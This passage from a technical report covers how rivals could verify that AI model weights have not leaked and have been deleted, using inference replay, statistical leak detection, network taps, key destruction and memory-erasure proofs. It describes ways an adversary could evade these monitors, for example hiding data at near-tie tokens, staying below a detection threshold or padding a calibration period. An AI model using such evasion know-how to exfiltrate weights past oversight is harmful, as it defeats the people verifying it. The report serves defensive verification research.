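The tests covered four models with 3 to 30 billion weights and used 500 prompts. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an adversary could use less than 0.5% of the tokens' theoretical information capacity, which slows a leak at least 200-fold. At 1,000 gigabytes of outgoing traffic a day, leaking a 1-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one.

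The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result. The abstract puts the rate below 10⁻², or 1 token in 100, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² *per cent*, or 1 in 10,000. The smaller figure is probably intended, because the paper's graphs plot the rate in per cent. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) also read it that way in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. An honest 500-token answer would contain about five false alarms at the higher rate, but only about one such answer in 20 would contain any at the lower rate.

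The 200-day estimate also depends on nobody compressing the weights. With 14-fold compression, the time-to-send formula gives 1,000 / (14 × 1,000 × 0.005), or about 14 days.

A bigger service would leak faster. Cankaya and colleagues convert the 0.5% into roughly 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, their example cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second. That is enough to send a terabyte in under three days, or in about four hours with 14-fold compression. They call this a worst case because it assumes that every chip is fully busy and the adversary controls every answer. But a dishonest developer does control every answer, and could keep the chips busy with invented customers.

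Replay therefore works best together with a low cap on outgoing data. The amount of hidden data that can leak depends on the number of tokens, so compressing answers to fit more of them under the cap also lets more hidden data through.

### Accumulating evidence over many answers

A verifier who knows the most that could leak still doesn't know whether anything is leaking. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) measured mismatches that occur without any leak on four models and found them in 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens. But between 41% and 87% of answers contained at least one, so an alarm that went off at every mismatch would be useless. Even a rule with a tiny chance of a false alarm per answer will eventually raise one if the verifier applies it to millions of answers.

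Their method uses the gap between the two highest totals. Rounding could easily reverse totals of 2.601 and 2.600, but it is an unlikely explanation for a mismatch when the totals are 2.6 and 2.3. The verifier first studies honest answers to estimate q, the share that contain a mismatch at a wide gap. It then keeps a running measure of evidence, which starts at 1, and after each answer multiplies it by

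1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a wide-gap mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The verifier sets λ, the weight it gives to the next answer, using only the answers it has already seen.

Suppose q is 10% and λ is 5. An answer with a wide-gap mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. For an honest server, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of it reaching 200 to 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. The full method averages seven such measures, each with a different definition of a wide gap. It also allows for a 0.5% chance that the verifier has set q too low, which brings the lifetime risk of a false alarm to 1%.

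The researchers tested the method against two adversaries. The weaker one can't see the seed, so it doesn't know which token the seed prescribes. The method caught it in all 1,000 simulated runs on each model, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms on honest traffic. The stronger adversary knows the seed and departs from the prescribed token only at near-ties, where honest mismatches are common. The table gives the share of runs in which the method caught this adversary within 250 answers.

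| Model | Slow leak (0.007–0.010 bits per token) | Medium leak (0.017–0.026) | Fast leak (0.030–0.047) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two mixture-of-experts models, OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, had three to four times as many honest mismatches per token as the other two, including more at wide gaps, which made it easier for the adversary to hide data. At the fastest rate that went unnoticed on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the adversary would need about 560 days to send out a 1-terabyte file with 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, or 40 days with 14-fold compression.

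This was a short test, since a busy service sends 250 answers very quickly. Longer monitoring should catch a leak that pushes the share of suspicious answers above q, but an adversary that stays below q could keep leaking indefinitely. The researchers estimated q from only 125 answers per model and deliberately erred on the high side. A larger sample would allow a tighter estimate, which would reduce how much an adversary could leak undetected.

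Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also turned Rinberg and colleagues' classification of tokens into a simple alarm that went off at the first "dangerous" one. It missed the weaker adversary completely and went off in at least 98% of honest runs. This is a slightly unfair comparison because Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine suspicious tokens into an alarm. But it does mean that an operator can't use their classification as an alarm without further work. (Warr, who works at Anthropic, contributed to both studies.)

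Neither method protects a small secret, and neither does a cap. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a 256-bit encryption key takes about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 answers of the length used in the test.

Estimating q also requires a period when the verifier knows that the server is honest. A developer worried about thieves may be able to arrange this, but a rival can't assume it. A dishonest developer could add mismatches during that period to make its server look noisier than it is, and then hide data in the difference.

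### Reproducing the rounding exactly

A rival would do better to remove the uncertainty about rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that a verifier can reproduce the original output bit for bit if the operator records the right details, including the chip type, the software versions, how the operator split the model between chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. The verifier doesn't need the same chips, because Cankaya's software can imitate several types of NVIDIA chip.

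In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) similarly used an ordinary processor to reproduce exactly the matrix multiplications that an NVIDIA chip had performed. Operators can also prevent much of the variation. According to Cankaya and colleagues, DeepSeek has published software for its V4 model that gives the same results however many requests the chips handle together, apparently with little loss of speed.

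With exact replay, a single mismatch would justify an investigation, and the verifier wouldn't need a trial period with an honest server. But Cankaya demonstrated full emulation on a model with only 4 billion weights and has not optimised it for speed. The emulation also fails if the server uses operations whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

### Making the log credible to a rival

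Replay can check only what is in the log. A dishonest developer could log a normal answer and send something else. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues propose placing network taps, which copy passing traffic, on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how the records could then support an inspection.

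1. The taps hash all the traffic in small groups of packets and send only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The prover receives a copy of the hashes and recomputes them, to check that the taps are sending nothing else. It stores the original traffic.
3. Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The prover loads the matching traffic, along with the details needed for replay, into an isolated facility on its own site.
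5. Computers belonging to each side separately check the traffic against the hashes and rerun the model.
6. If they agree, the facility releases a short verdict to both sides. If they disagree, it releases nothing and an investigation begins.

A prover that can't produce traffic matching a hash has failed the check. A replay that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, since the cause might be cheating, a false record or a technical fault. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate such cases, because a prover could otherwise blame every discrepancy on a malfunction.

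The design does not rely on any chip that both sides have to trust. Its splitters contain no electronics and can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope. When the equipment needs random numbers, each side commits to one before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so neither side controls the result. The parties could use the same method to generate the seeds for replay.

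The taps would also rewrite unused packet fields and send packets on a fixed schedule, since both the fields and the timing could carry hidden information. Some small channels for leaks would remain. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a 200,000-chip cluster could leak about 1,250 bits a day through faked hardware failures, which is far too slow for sending weights but enough for four encryption keys a day.

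### How many answers to check

Random checks work well against crude cheating. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a prover that falsified 1% of its records, regardless of the size of the data centre.

Sending the weights slowly doesn't help the prover either, provided the verifier keeps checking. Suppose the prover wants to send out 71 gigabytes of compressed weights under false records, and its normal traffic is 1,000 gigabytes a day. If it sends everything in one day, 7.1% of that day's records are false. If it spreads the weights over 71 days, 0.1% of each day's records are false. With 300 checks a day, the verifier can expect to check about 21 false records over the whole transfer in either case, and the chance that it checks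 none is less than one in a billion. This calculation assumes the verifier recognises every false record it checks, so it doesn't cover data that the prover has disguised as rounding errors.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the prover for a data centre with 100,000 chips would need up to 1,260 petabytes of storage a year, on drives costing about €22.5 million. That is under 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and packaging the data better could reduce it greatly.

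The protected facility is a bigger concern for the prover because the verifier's computers would work directly on the prover's weights. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter there. The custody record would also have to include the copy of the weights inside the facility.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the facility. In one demonstration Cankaya cites, proving a single pass over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-weight model took 803 seconds on one chip. That might be fast enough for occasional checks on small models, but current proofs don't reproduce the chips' rounding.

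### What exists so far

| Part of the system | Already built | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial products, including 60 devices that monitor the Frankfurt stock exchange's network | Versions tested against a hostile state |
| Rewriting and retiming packets | A prototype that handles 100 gigabits per second, but whose users have to trust its operator | A version that works between rivals |
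| Combined gateway with taps and hashing | A simulation that runs at about 39 megabits per second | The hardware |
| Statistical replay | Tests on models with up to 32 billion weights | Tests on frontier models |
| Exact replay | An emulator for a small model | Enough speed for routine use |
| Protected facility | Simpler devices for inspecting nuclear warheads | A working facility for AI |

Cankaya and colleagues describe their design as "conceptual for now". They expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, which is plausible because many of the parts are on sale. Making the design withstand attacks by a state that has years to study it would take much longer.

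It is also unclear how much of a data centre's traffic the verifier could replay. Remote logins, temperature reports and file transfers all produce traffic that no model generates. The parties would have to restrict this traffic or find other ways to explain it. Otherwise a developer could hide weights in it without changing its chatbot's answers.

### What a clean record proves

A clean record limits how much data could have leaked through the monitored cables during monitoring. In the earlier example, up to 45 gigabytes could have left during training, which is 26 gigabytes short of a complete compressed copy. If replay limits hidden data to 0.5% of the service's 10 gigabytes a day, at most 0.05 gigabytes can leak each day, and the rest of the copy would take about 530 days. The verifier can therefore rule out a complete transfer through those cables for nearly a year and a half, if the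 estimates of compression and leakage are right.

As with a cap, the limit doesn't cover disks carried out of the building, hidden radio transmitters, or copies that left before the monitoring began.

A verifier can recheck stored traffic later with better tools, which a live inspection doesn't allow. A developer that hides data in its model's answers today therefore risks being caught by any detection method that researchers invent while the records still exist.

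## Deleting weights by destroying keys and storage media

Suppose monitoring has convinced a verifier that no copy of a model ever left the developer's site. To delete the model, the developer still has to make every copy at the site unreadable, and an ordinary delete command doesn't do that.

### What a delete command leaves behind

A computer keeps an index of where each file is stored on its disks. Deleting a file usually just removes its entry from the index and marks the space as free, because overwriting a terabyte of data would take much longer. The data stay on the disk until the computer reuses the space, and recovery software can often retrieve them before then.

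Solid-state drives, which use flash memory, make old data harder to remove. Flash wears out with use, and a drive can't rewrite a small area without first erasing the large block around it. So when the computer overwrites a file, the drive writes the new data elsewhere and may leave the old data in place for a while. The drive also has spare memory that the computer can't address. A draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) gives the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of memory, of which the user can reach only 900. If the user filled this drive with zeros, up to 124 gigabytes of old data could remain, about an eighth of a 1-terabyte model.

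*Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (Wei, Grupp and colleagues, 2011) tested erasure methods by reading the flash chips directly afterwards. Overwriting all the addressable space twice usually, but not always, removed everything. The drives' built-in erase commands were effective, but manufacturers had sometimes implemented them incorrectly. Methods for erasing a single file did worst, each leaving at least 10 megabytes of a 1,000-megabyte file, according to the research group's page, *Non-Volatile Systems Laboratory* (2011).

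Those drives are long obsolete, and the standards have changed too. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published a stricter standard, IEEE 2883. Returna's *IEEE 2883 vs NIST 800-88*, a commercial guide, reports that the standard treats one common erase command as unreliable unless the manufacturer confirms that it works, and that it no longer accepts shredding as a way to destroy a drive. The current version of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, Revision 2 (September 2025), leaves most technical details to IEEE 2883 and similar specifications, and adds advice on when to trust a manufacturer's erase commands.

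### Clear, purge and destroy

NIST's guideline divides erasure methods into three grades, which Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft defines by how hard it would be to recover the data.

| Grade | What the owner does | Whom it should stop | The drive afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites everything the computer can address, or resets the device | Someone using simple recovery tools | Usable |
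| Purge | Uses special commands that reach the whole drive, or erases its encryption key | An advanced laboratory | Usually reusable |
| Destroy | Burns, melts or dissolves the drive | An advanced laboratory | Gone |

Clearing is too weak for an agreement between states, because states have advanced laboratories. Purging should be enough if the drive does what it reports. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise checking that the erase tool finished without errors, but they consider it unnecessary to read back samples of the drive unless the organisation requires it. They also concede that users may not be able to tell how a manufacturer implemented an erase command.

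That is a reasonable amount of checking for a hospital disposing of its own old drives, since the hospital wants the data gone. A rival state can't assume that a developer wants its weights gone, and the developer could alter a drive's internal software to report an erasure that never happened.

Even physical destruction has to be thorough. The draft advises against shredding or pulverising drives unless they held only the least sensitive data, partly because modern drives store data densely. A 2-terabyte microSD card stores about 12 gigabytes per square millimetre on average, so a fragment measuring 2 by 2 millimetres could contain 48 gigabytes. Reading it would be very difficult, and one fragment is not a working model, but melting the card leaves no fragments to read.

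### Erasing the key instead of the data

A developer that rents cloud storage can't melt the disks, and may not know which ones hold its files. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that cryptographic erasure, which destroys the key to encrypted data, may then be the only workable option. On a drive with built-in encryption, it works like this:

1. Before any data arrive, the drive generates a random key k.
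2. The drive encrypts the weights W as they arrive and stores only the result, C = E(k, W).
3. The drive also encrypts k under a second key, q, and stores E(q, k). The second key is called a wrapping key.
4. To delete the weights, the drive overwrites every stored copy of k, or of q.
5. C stays on the drive, but nobody can turn it back into W.

Destroying the key takes a fraction of a second, whereas overwriting a 10-terabyte drive at one gigabyte per second takes nearly three hours. Any copies of C on other disks become unreadable at the same moment, including those the developer has forgotten about or a thief has taken.

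Destroying the key works only if the developer encrypted the weights before first storing them. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on key destruction if anyone put sensitive data on the drive before turning on encryption, because the unencrypted data may still be there.

The key also has to be hard to guess, as a random 256-bit key is. If the software instead calculates q from a password of eight lowercase letters, there are only 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible passwords. A computer that tried a million per second would get through them in two and a half days, so it could recover q even after the drive had erased it, and then use q to unlock k.

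Every other copy of the key must also be destroyed. Companies often back up their keys or leave a copy with a third party for emergencies, and encryption software may store keys in ordinary files. Finally, there must be no readable copy of the weights anywhere else.

### Proving that the key is gone

Destroying the encryption key deletes the weights only if no readable copy of the weights and no copy of the key remains. The verifier no longer has to find the encrypted copies, but still needs proof that no copy of the key exists. Because the key is also a file, this is the same problem as proving that no copy of the weights exists. If the developer encrypts the key under a second key and destroys the second one, the verifier needs the same proof for the second key, and likewise for any further keys the developer adds.

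Inspectors don't have to rule out hidden copies of a key if nobody ever had a chance to copy it. If a chip generated the key internally and can't output it, the only copy is in that chip, and inspectors can watch someone destroy the chip. They still have to trust that the chip works as described, which is hard to establish between rivals.

Splitting the key is another option. If three parties hold shares and all three are needed to unlock the model, any one of them can delete it by destroying its own share. A state that does this doesn't need proof from anyone else, because it knows whether it kept a copy. This is the best available answer to the regress between rivals, but it only works if no party ever had the whole key. Any chips that ran the model did have it, so the verifier would also need evidence that each chip had erased the key. If any two of the three shares could unlock the model,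 at least two parties would have to destroy theirs, so no state could be certain on its own.

### Early and late encryption

Destroying keys gives very different results depending on when encryption began. Suppose one developer encrypts its model inside protected chips from the first of 2,160 checkpoints. Another trains and uses a similar model for a year without this protection, then encrypts every copy it can find. Both later destroy their keys.

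| Condition | Encrypted from the first checkpoint | Encrypted after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption came before storage | Yes, for every checkpoint | No, and old drives may still hold readable data |
| The key is strong | Yes, if the chip generates good random numbers | Yes, if the software does |
| No other copy of the key exists | Depends on the security of the chips that held it | Depends on the chips, and on staff if they handled the key |
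| No readable copy exists elsewhere | Likely, if the chips never released one | Unknown, since backups, cloud hosts or thieves may have one |
| What destroying the key achieves | All the checkpoints become unreadable, including lost and stolen ones | Only the encrypted copies become unreadable |

The first developer has strong evidence of deletion, although nobody can yet train a frontier model this way. The second has little more evidence than if it had just wiped the copies it knew about. It should purge or destroy every drive that ever held readable weights, but even then it could not rule out copies made elsewhere during the year.

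A hospital that received only encrypted weights is in much the same position as the first developer, so destroying its key when the licence ends is a good way to delete its copy.

### Encrypted copies that outlast the key

Anyone who keeps the encrypted file can wait for a way to break the encryption. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The risk differs between the two kinds of encryption involved.

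Symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to lock and unlock a file, is the usual choice for files as large as model weights. The most common cipher, AES, looks likely to stay safe for a long time. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview improved the best-known attack on a weakened form of AES-128 that has 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the attack needs 2¹⁰⁵ (about 4 × 10³¹) pieces of data chosen by the attacker. A 1-terabyte file contains only about 6 × 10¹⁰ blocks of the size AES uses, and a thief can't choose them. A large quantum computer could reduce the search for a 256-bit key from 2²⁵⁶ steps to roughly 2¹²⁸, but that is still far out of reach.

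Public-key encryption, which lets a sender lock a message that only the recipient can open, often protects the key k when one chip sends it to another. Even after both chips erase k, someone who recorded that message could recover k, and with it the weights, by breaking the public-key scheme years later. A large enough quantum computer could break older schemes such as RSA, so NIST has standardised a lattice-based replacement called ML-KEM.

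On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of the lattice problems behind such schemes. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement from a group of cryptographers, concludes that the attack falls far short of breaking NIST's standards. Against the smallest version of ML-KEM, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, so guessing a 256-bit key would be easier. The attack is important because the number of operations it needs grows unexpectedly slowly as one dimension of the lattice, n, increases. ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and gains strength by adding components.

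The group expects improvements to the attack but doesn't know whether they will threaten real systems. In *Now It Can Be Told*, computer scientist Aaronson (2026) is more pessimistic about the theory, writing that nobody can now consider these problems hard for quantum computers, although the attack is impractical. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards and wants organisations to adopt them faster.

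The older schemes are the more urgent concern because breaking them would take far fewer quantum resources, as CIRG notes. On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some current cryptography, but the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that this discovery was separate from the lattice work but would not name the algorithms.

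A developer that plans to delete weights by destroying a key should avoid sending the key under public-key encryption. If it must, it should combine ML-KEM with a scheme based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. It should also destroy the encrypted copies it can find. A random key as long as the file, used once, would make the encryption permanently unbreakable, but the developer would have to prove that it had deleted a terabyte-long key.

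### What a certificate proves

After erasing a drive, an organisation can complete a certificate of sanitisation. The fields in Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft include the drive's manufacturer, model and serial number, the grade of erasure, the technique and tool used, and the method of checking the result. The person who checked the result adds their name, position and signature, with the date and place. Oracle's sample certificate lists the serial number, erasure level and status of each component, and includes a statement that random sampling confirmed the erasure.

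An honest certificate proves that somebody treated a named device by a named procedure. The draft has no field identifying the files that were on the device, and information about backups is optional. Chandramouli and Hibbard acknowledge that unless an organisation tracks its drives throughout their lives, the records "only show that specific media was sanitized".

Tracking drives makes destruction certificates much more useful, because drives can be counted and files can't. If a developer's purchase records show 10,000 drives of 10 terabytes each and it has certificates for 9,990, the missing ten could hold 100 copies of a 1-terabyte model. A verifier can demand an explanation for those ten, but this check misses any drive that somebody bought privately.

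### Destroying drives in front of a rival

The developer's own staff sign these certificates, so a rival state would want to watch. NIST wrote its guideline for organisations that dispose of their own equipment, but two states could adapt it:

1. Inspectors match each drive's serial number to the inventory and check that its seal is unbroken.
2. A sealed pass-or-fail computer compares the files on the drives with the registered hashes.
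3. The developer erases the encryption keys, so that an inspector who pocketed a fragment would learn nothing. Chandramouli and Hibbard suggest the same precaution for companies that send drives away for erasure.
4. Workers melt or burn the drives while the inspectors watch.
5. The inspectors examine the remains.

The inspectors would no longer have to rely on a signature or a drive's report that it had erased itself. The hash check would also stop the developer from presenting blank drives with copied labels, the equivalent of presenting a dummy warhead. The inspectors in South Africa had no comparable assurance about the weapons programme's documents.

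Inspectors who watch drives being destroyed can confirm the destruction of only the drives that the developer brought out. Destroying the drives could also eliminate evidence, since they might contain logs or timestamps that suggest earlier copying, so inspectors should secure those records first.

Destroying drives is affordable, but the AI chips that ran the model are much more valuable, and their owner may want to reuse them for other, permitted models. If those machines stay in service, the verifier needs evidence that the weights are gone from their memory.

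## Proving that a machine's memory has been overwritten

A verifier can get evidence that a machine's memory has been overwritten by making the machine show that it is storing something else. If a machine has room for exactly 100 terabytes and demonstrably holds 100 terabytes of the verifier's random data, it has no room for a model's weights. Computer scientists call this a proof of secure erasure.

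### Filling the memory

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) introduced the method for cheap devices, such as wireless sensors, that may contain malicious software. The basic version has three steps.

1. The verifier sends the device as many random bits as its writable memory can hold.
2. The device writes them over everything it was storing.
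3. The device sends the bits back, and the verifier compares them with its own record.

Random data can't be compressed, so a device that keeps 100 bits of old data has to discard 100 random bits. Its chance of guessing them all later is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. The verifier therefore doesn't need to trust the device's software, because malicious software can pass only by storing all the random data, which means overwriting itself. The one exception is a small program in read-only memory that runs the test.

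The device can return a short fingerprint of the data instead of sending it all back. An ordinary hash would be unsafe because the device could compute it as the data arrived, discarding each piece along the way. Perito and Tsudik instead use a keyed fingerprint, like the one in a proof of retrievability. The key is the last part of the random data to arrive, so the device has to keep everything else until then. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and computing the fastest fingerprint took 28 seconds.

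The verifier still has to know how much memory the machine has. Perito and Tsudik point out that no software test can work if the prover can modify the hardware. A developer could do this by fitting an undeclared memory chip to its own server. Solid-state drives are a particular problem because the random data would not reach their spare memory. A developer could alter the internal software of NIST's example drive to hide a 71-gigabyte compressed copy of the 1-terabyte model in the drive's spare memory. Inspectors would therefore need to examine the hardware before the test.

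### Checking a sample

The verifier can save time by asking for the contents of k randomly chosen locations. A prover that is missing a fraction f of the data passes every check with probability

(1 − f)ᵏ

Suppose the developer hides the 71-gigabyte copy in a system with 100 terabytes of memory, so f is 0.00071. It would pass 1,000 checks about half the time, but 10,000 checks only about once in 1,200 attempts. (In Perito and Tsudik's own example, 1% of the data is missing and the verifier makes 512 checks. They print a detection rate of 99.94%, but the formula gives about 99.4%.)

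Sampling the memory would almost certainly miss a 32-byte encryption key. A fingerprint of the whole memory could expose the key, provided the machine had no unchecked working space.

### Help from another machine

The method's main weakness is that the prover can keep the weights by passing the random data to a second machine and forwarding the verifier's questions to it. Perito and Tsudik assumed that the device communicates with nobody else during the test, and suggested jamming its radio signals. Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, objects that attackers can get around jamming and that it may be illegal on some radio bands. The paper also proves, under standard assumptions, that no protocol is secure if the second machine can be arbitrarily close to the verifier. If that machine must stay beyond some fixed distance, a secure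 protocol exists.

Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, use a time limit to stop a distant helper from answering for the device. The verifier asks for one random block at a time and rejects any answer that arrives late. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the verifier allows one microsecond, a helper more than 150 metres away can't answer in time. The device can stay connected during the test, as long as outside communication is too slow to help.

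Their first protocol sends random data, as Perito and Tsudik's does. The second sends only a short seed, from which the device computes the data itself. This saves a lot of communication but creates another way to cheat, since the device could discard some data and recompute it when asked. To prevent this, the protocol makes each value depend on earlier ones:

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pⱼ))

Each position's value is a hash that depends on the values at certain earlier positions. Recomputing a missing value requires a long chain of hashes, which takes longer than the time limit. A third protocol uses a simpler pattern of dependencies, which makes it faster but less secure.

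### Tests on small devices

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compared seven protocols on three microcontrollers, the small processors used in sensors and appliances. The verifier was a laptop about a metre away, connected over Bluetooth. The table shows the total time for six of the protocols, using the fastest hash function for each device. The seventh performed almost the same as Perito and Tsudik's.

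| Method | Allows for a distant helper | Memory erased | F5529, 2 KB | FR5994, 2 KB | CC2652, 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik: random data and a fingerprint | No | All | 2.9 s | 2.4 s | 23.2 s |
| Older seed method | No | All | 10.0 s | 3.2 s | 1.9 s |
| Older seed method designed for larger memories | No | 1/32 | 16.7 s | 5.1 s | 1.3 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues: random data | Yes | 90% | 6.8 s | 6.8 s | 29.7 s |
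| Bursuc and colleagues: seed | Yes | 90% | 31.1 s | 13.3 s | 8.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues: simpler seed version | Yes | 90% | 18.3 s | 9.3 s | 7.2 s |

The 90% figure comes from making 71 timed checks and accepting a 1 in 1,000 chance that a cheater passes. Proving that a device has erased 99% of its memory would take hundreds of checks.

No protocol was best on every device. Sending random data worked well on the two slower processors but badly on the CC2652, whose newer Bluetooth system added more delay to each message. The older seed method did surprisingly well, even though its computing time grows with the square of the memory size. That growth would make it too slow for AI servers, since 100 terabytes is more than 12 billion times 8 kilobytes.

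### Wiping an AI server

The engineering company Amodo has adapted Bursuc and colleagues' seed method to AI hardware, as samdorey reports in *Memory Wipes*. The company first tested it on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer with 2 gigabytes of working memory. It then timed the calculations on a server with an NVIDIA H200 chip and used those timings to estimate how long a larger GB200 compute tray, one of the units that slide into a rack, would take.

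A rack can hold about 500 terabytes across its memory and disks, so filling it with random data sent through a 400-gigabit connection would take two to three hours. Computing the data inside the machine avoids that delay but requires the machine to compute many intermediate values that it never keeps. For 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) of memory, Amodo needed 4.4 billion stored values but had to compute 9.1 trillion in total, which would take more than 60 hours.

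Amodo reduced the wiping time by dividing the memory into chunks. Smaller chunks are faster to fill, but they also make missing values easier to recompute. The server's main processor can compute about 40,900 hashes in one millisecond, the time limit Amodo assumed. Amodo therefore chose chunks in which recomputing a missing value takes at least 65,536 hashes. It estimated that wiping a GB200 tray's main memory and AI chip memory with these chunks would take 43 minutes. The estimate is preliminary because Amodo scaled it up from different hardware and had already corrected an earlier analysis that left out part of the security requirement.

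A limit of one millisecond would stop the main processor from recomputing the data, but it would not stop a nearby machine from supplying it. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in that time, so the other machine could in principle be 100 kilometres away. Amodo considers the limit generous, because reading memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and fast network switches add only microseconds. A verifier could set a tighter limit, but servers in the same rack might still help each other. Amodo therefore says the prover must wipe all connected machines at once.

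Some memory has to hold the wiping software. Amodo overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes on the Raspberry Pi, and expects to leave less than 1 gibibyte unwiped on larger systems. If 1 gibibyte remained unwiped on every tray, a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, four to a tray, would have about 27 terabytes of unwiped memory. That is enough for about 27 copies of the 1-terabyte model, although the wiping software would occupy some of the space. Perito and Tsudik suggest including working memory in the fingerprint, because the verifier can calculate what that memory should contain. Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe the memory in network switches.

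### Chip memory and disks

Disks take much longer to wipe than chip memory. Amodo tested a 1-terabyte drive advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes per second. It slowed sharply after about 12 gibibytes and averaged only 160 mebibytes (168 megabytes) per second over the whole drive.

The table extends these results to a facility that has 10,000 storage drives of 10 terabytes each in addition to the disks in its compute trays. It assumes that all the trays work at the same time and that computing the random data never slows the disks.

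| What the prover wipes | Further assumptions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Main and AI chip memory in every tray | Amodo's estimate for a GB200 tray | 43 minutes |
| 15 TB of disks in every tray | Each tray fills one disk at a time at 168 MB per second | 25 hours |
| The 10,000 storage drives | All drives fill at once at 168 MB per second | 17 hours |
| The 10,000 storage drives | All drives fill at once at 1,000 MB per second | 2.8 hours |
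| The 10,000 storage drives | The verifier sends all the random data through one 400-gigabit link | 23 days |

Destroying the disks would be quicker for a one-off deletion and would leave only the memory in the trays to wipe. The developer could copy its permitted files to new disks first, but inspectors would have to check those files for hidden weights.

### Testing what stays in a chip's memory

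A wipe interrupts the machine's work, so a verifier might also want a test that runs while the machine is in use. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tried filling part of a chip's memory with random data and checking at unpredictable times that the data was still there. They put 60 gigabytes on an NVIDIA H100 and asked for a fingerprint that required reading the data in an unpredictable order. The fingerprint took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's main memory instead of on the chip.

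Answers to the test also slowed down when the researchers ran a large model, Qwen2.5-72B, on the same chip. The model needed more memory than the chip had, so some of the random data moved to main memory. The checks came at random intervals of up to two minutes and had little effect on power use or on the speed of permitted models. But the random data takes up most of the chip's memory, so the test suits idle chips better than busy ones.

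Monfared and colleagues describe the result as an indicator rather than a proof, and give no rates for false alarms or missed violations. An identical chip elsewhere could also respond in place of the one being tested. The test could make it harder to run an undeclared model on chips that are supposed to be idle. It provides little evidence of deletion, because the weights could be stored on a disk or in main memory while the chip passed every check.

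### Copies that a wipe would miss

A successful proof of erasure shows that a particular machine held essentially nothing except the verifier's data and the wiping software at the time of the test. The developer can still keep the weights on a machine that it never presents, or copy them to a disk before the test, unplug the disk, and load them back afterward. More thorough wiping prevents neither, so the verifier also has to know which machines exist and control what data goes in and out of them.

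### Wiping a monitored cluster repeatedly

Wipes become more useful when the verifier repeats them inside a cluster whose doors and network connections it already monitors. Suppose unexplained data can enter the cluster at no more than I gigabytes per day, and the prover wipes everything inside every t days. The unexplained data can't add up to a complete copy of the weights if

I × t < S / c

As before, S is the size of the weights and c is the greatest compression anyone could achieve. For the 1-terabyte model with 14-fold compression, S / c is about 71 gigabytes. If I is 10 gigabytes per day and the prover wipes the cluster every three days, at most 30 gigabytes can accumulate, which is less than half of a compressed copy.

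This requires a cap on incoming as well as outgoing data, because a developer could send in pieces of the weights disguised as customers' questions. The permitted models would not count towards the cap, since the verifier could check their hashes when the prover reloaded them after each wipe.

Repeated wipes would also disrupt secret training inside the cluster, because the developer would lose its undeclared checkpoints every three days unless it could get them past the network taps and bring them back later. But wipes, like caps on outgoing data, would do little to stop small add-ons to a permitted model.

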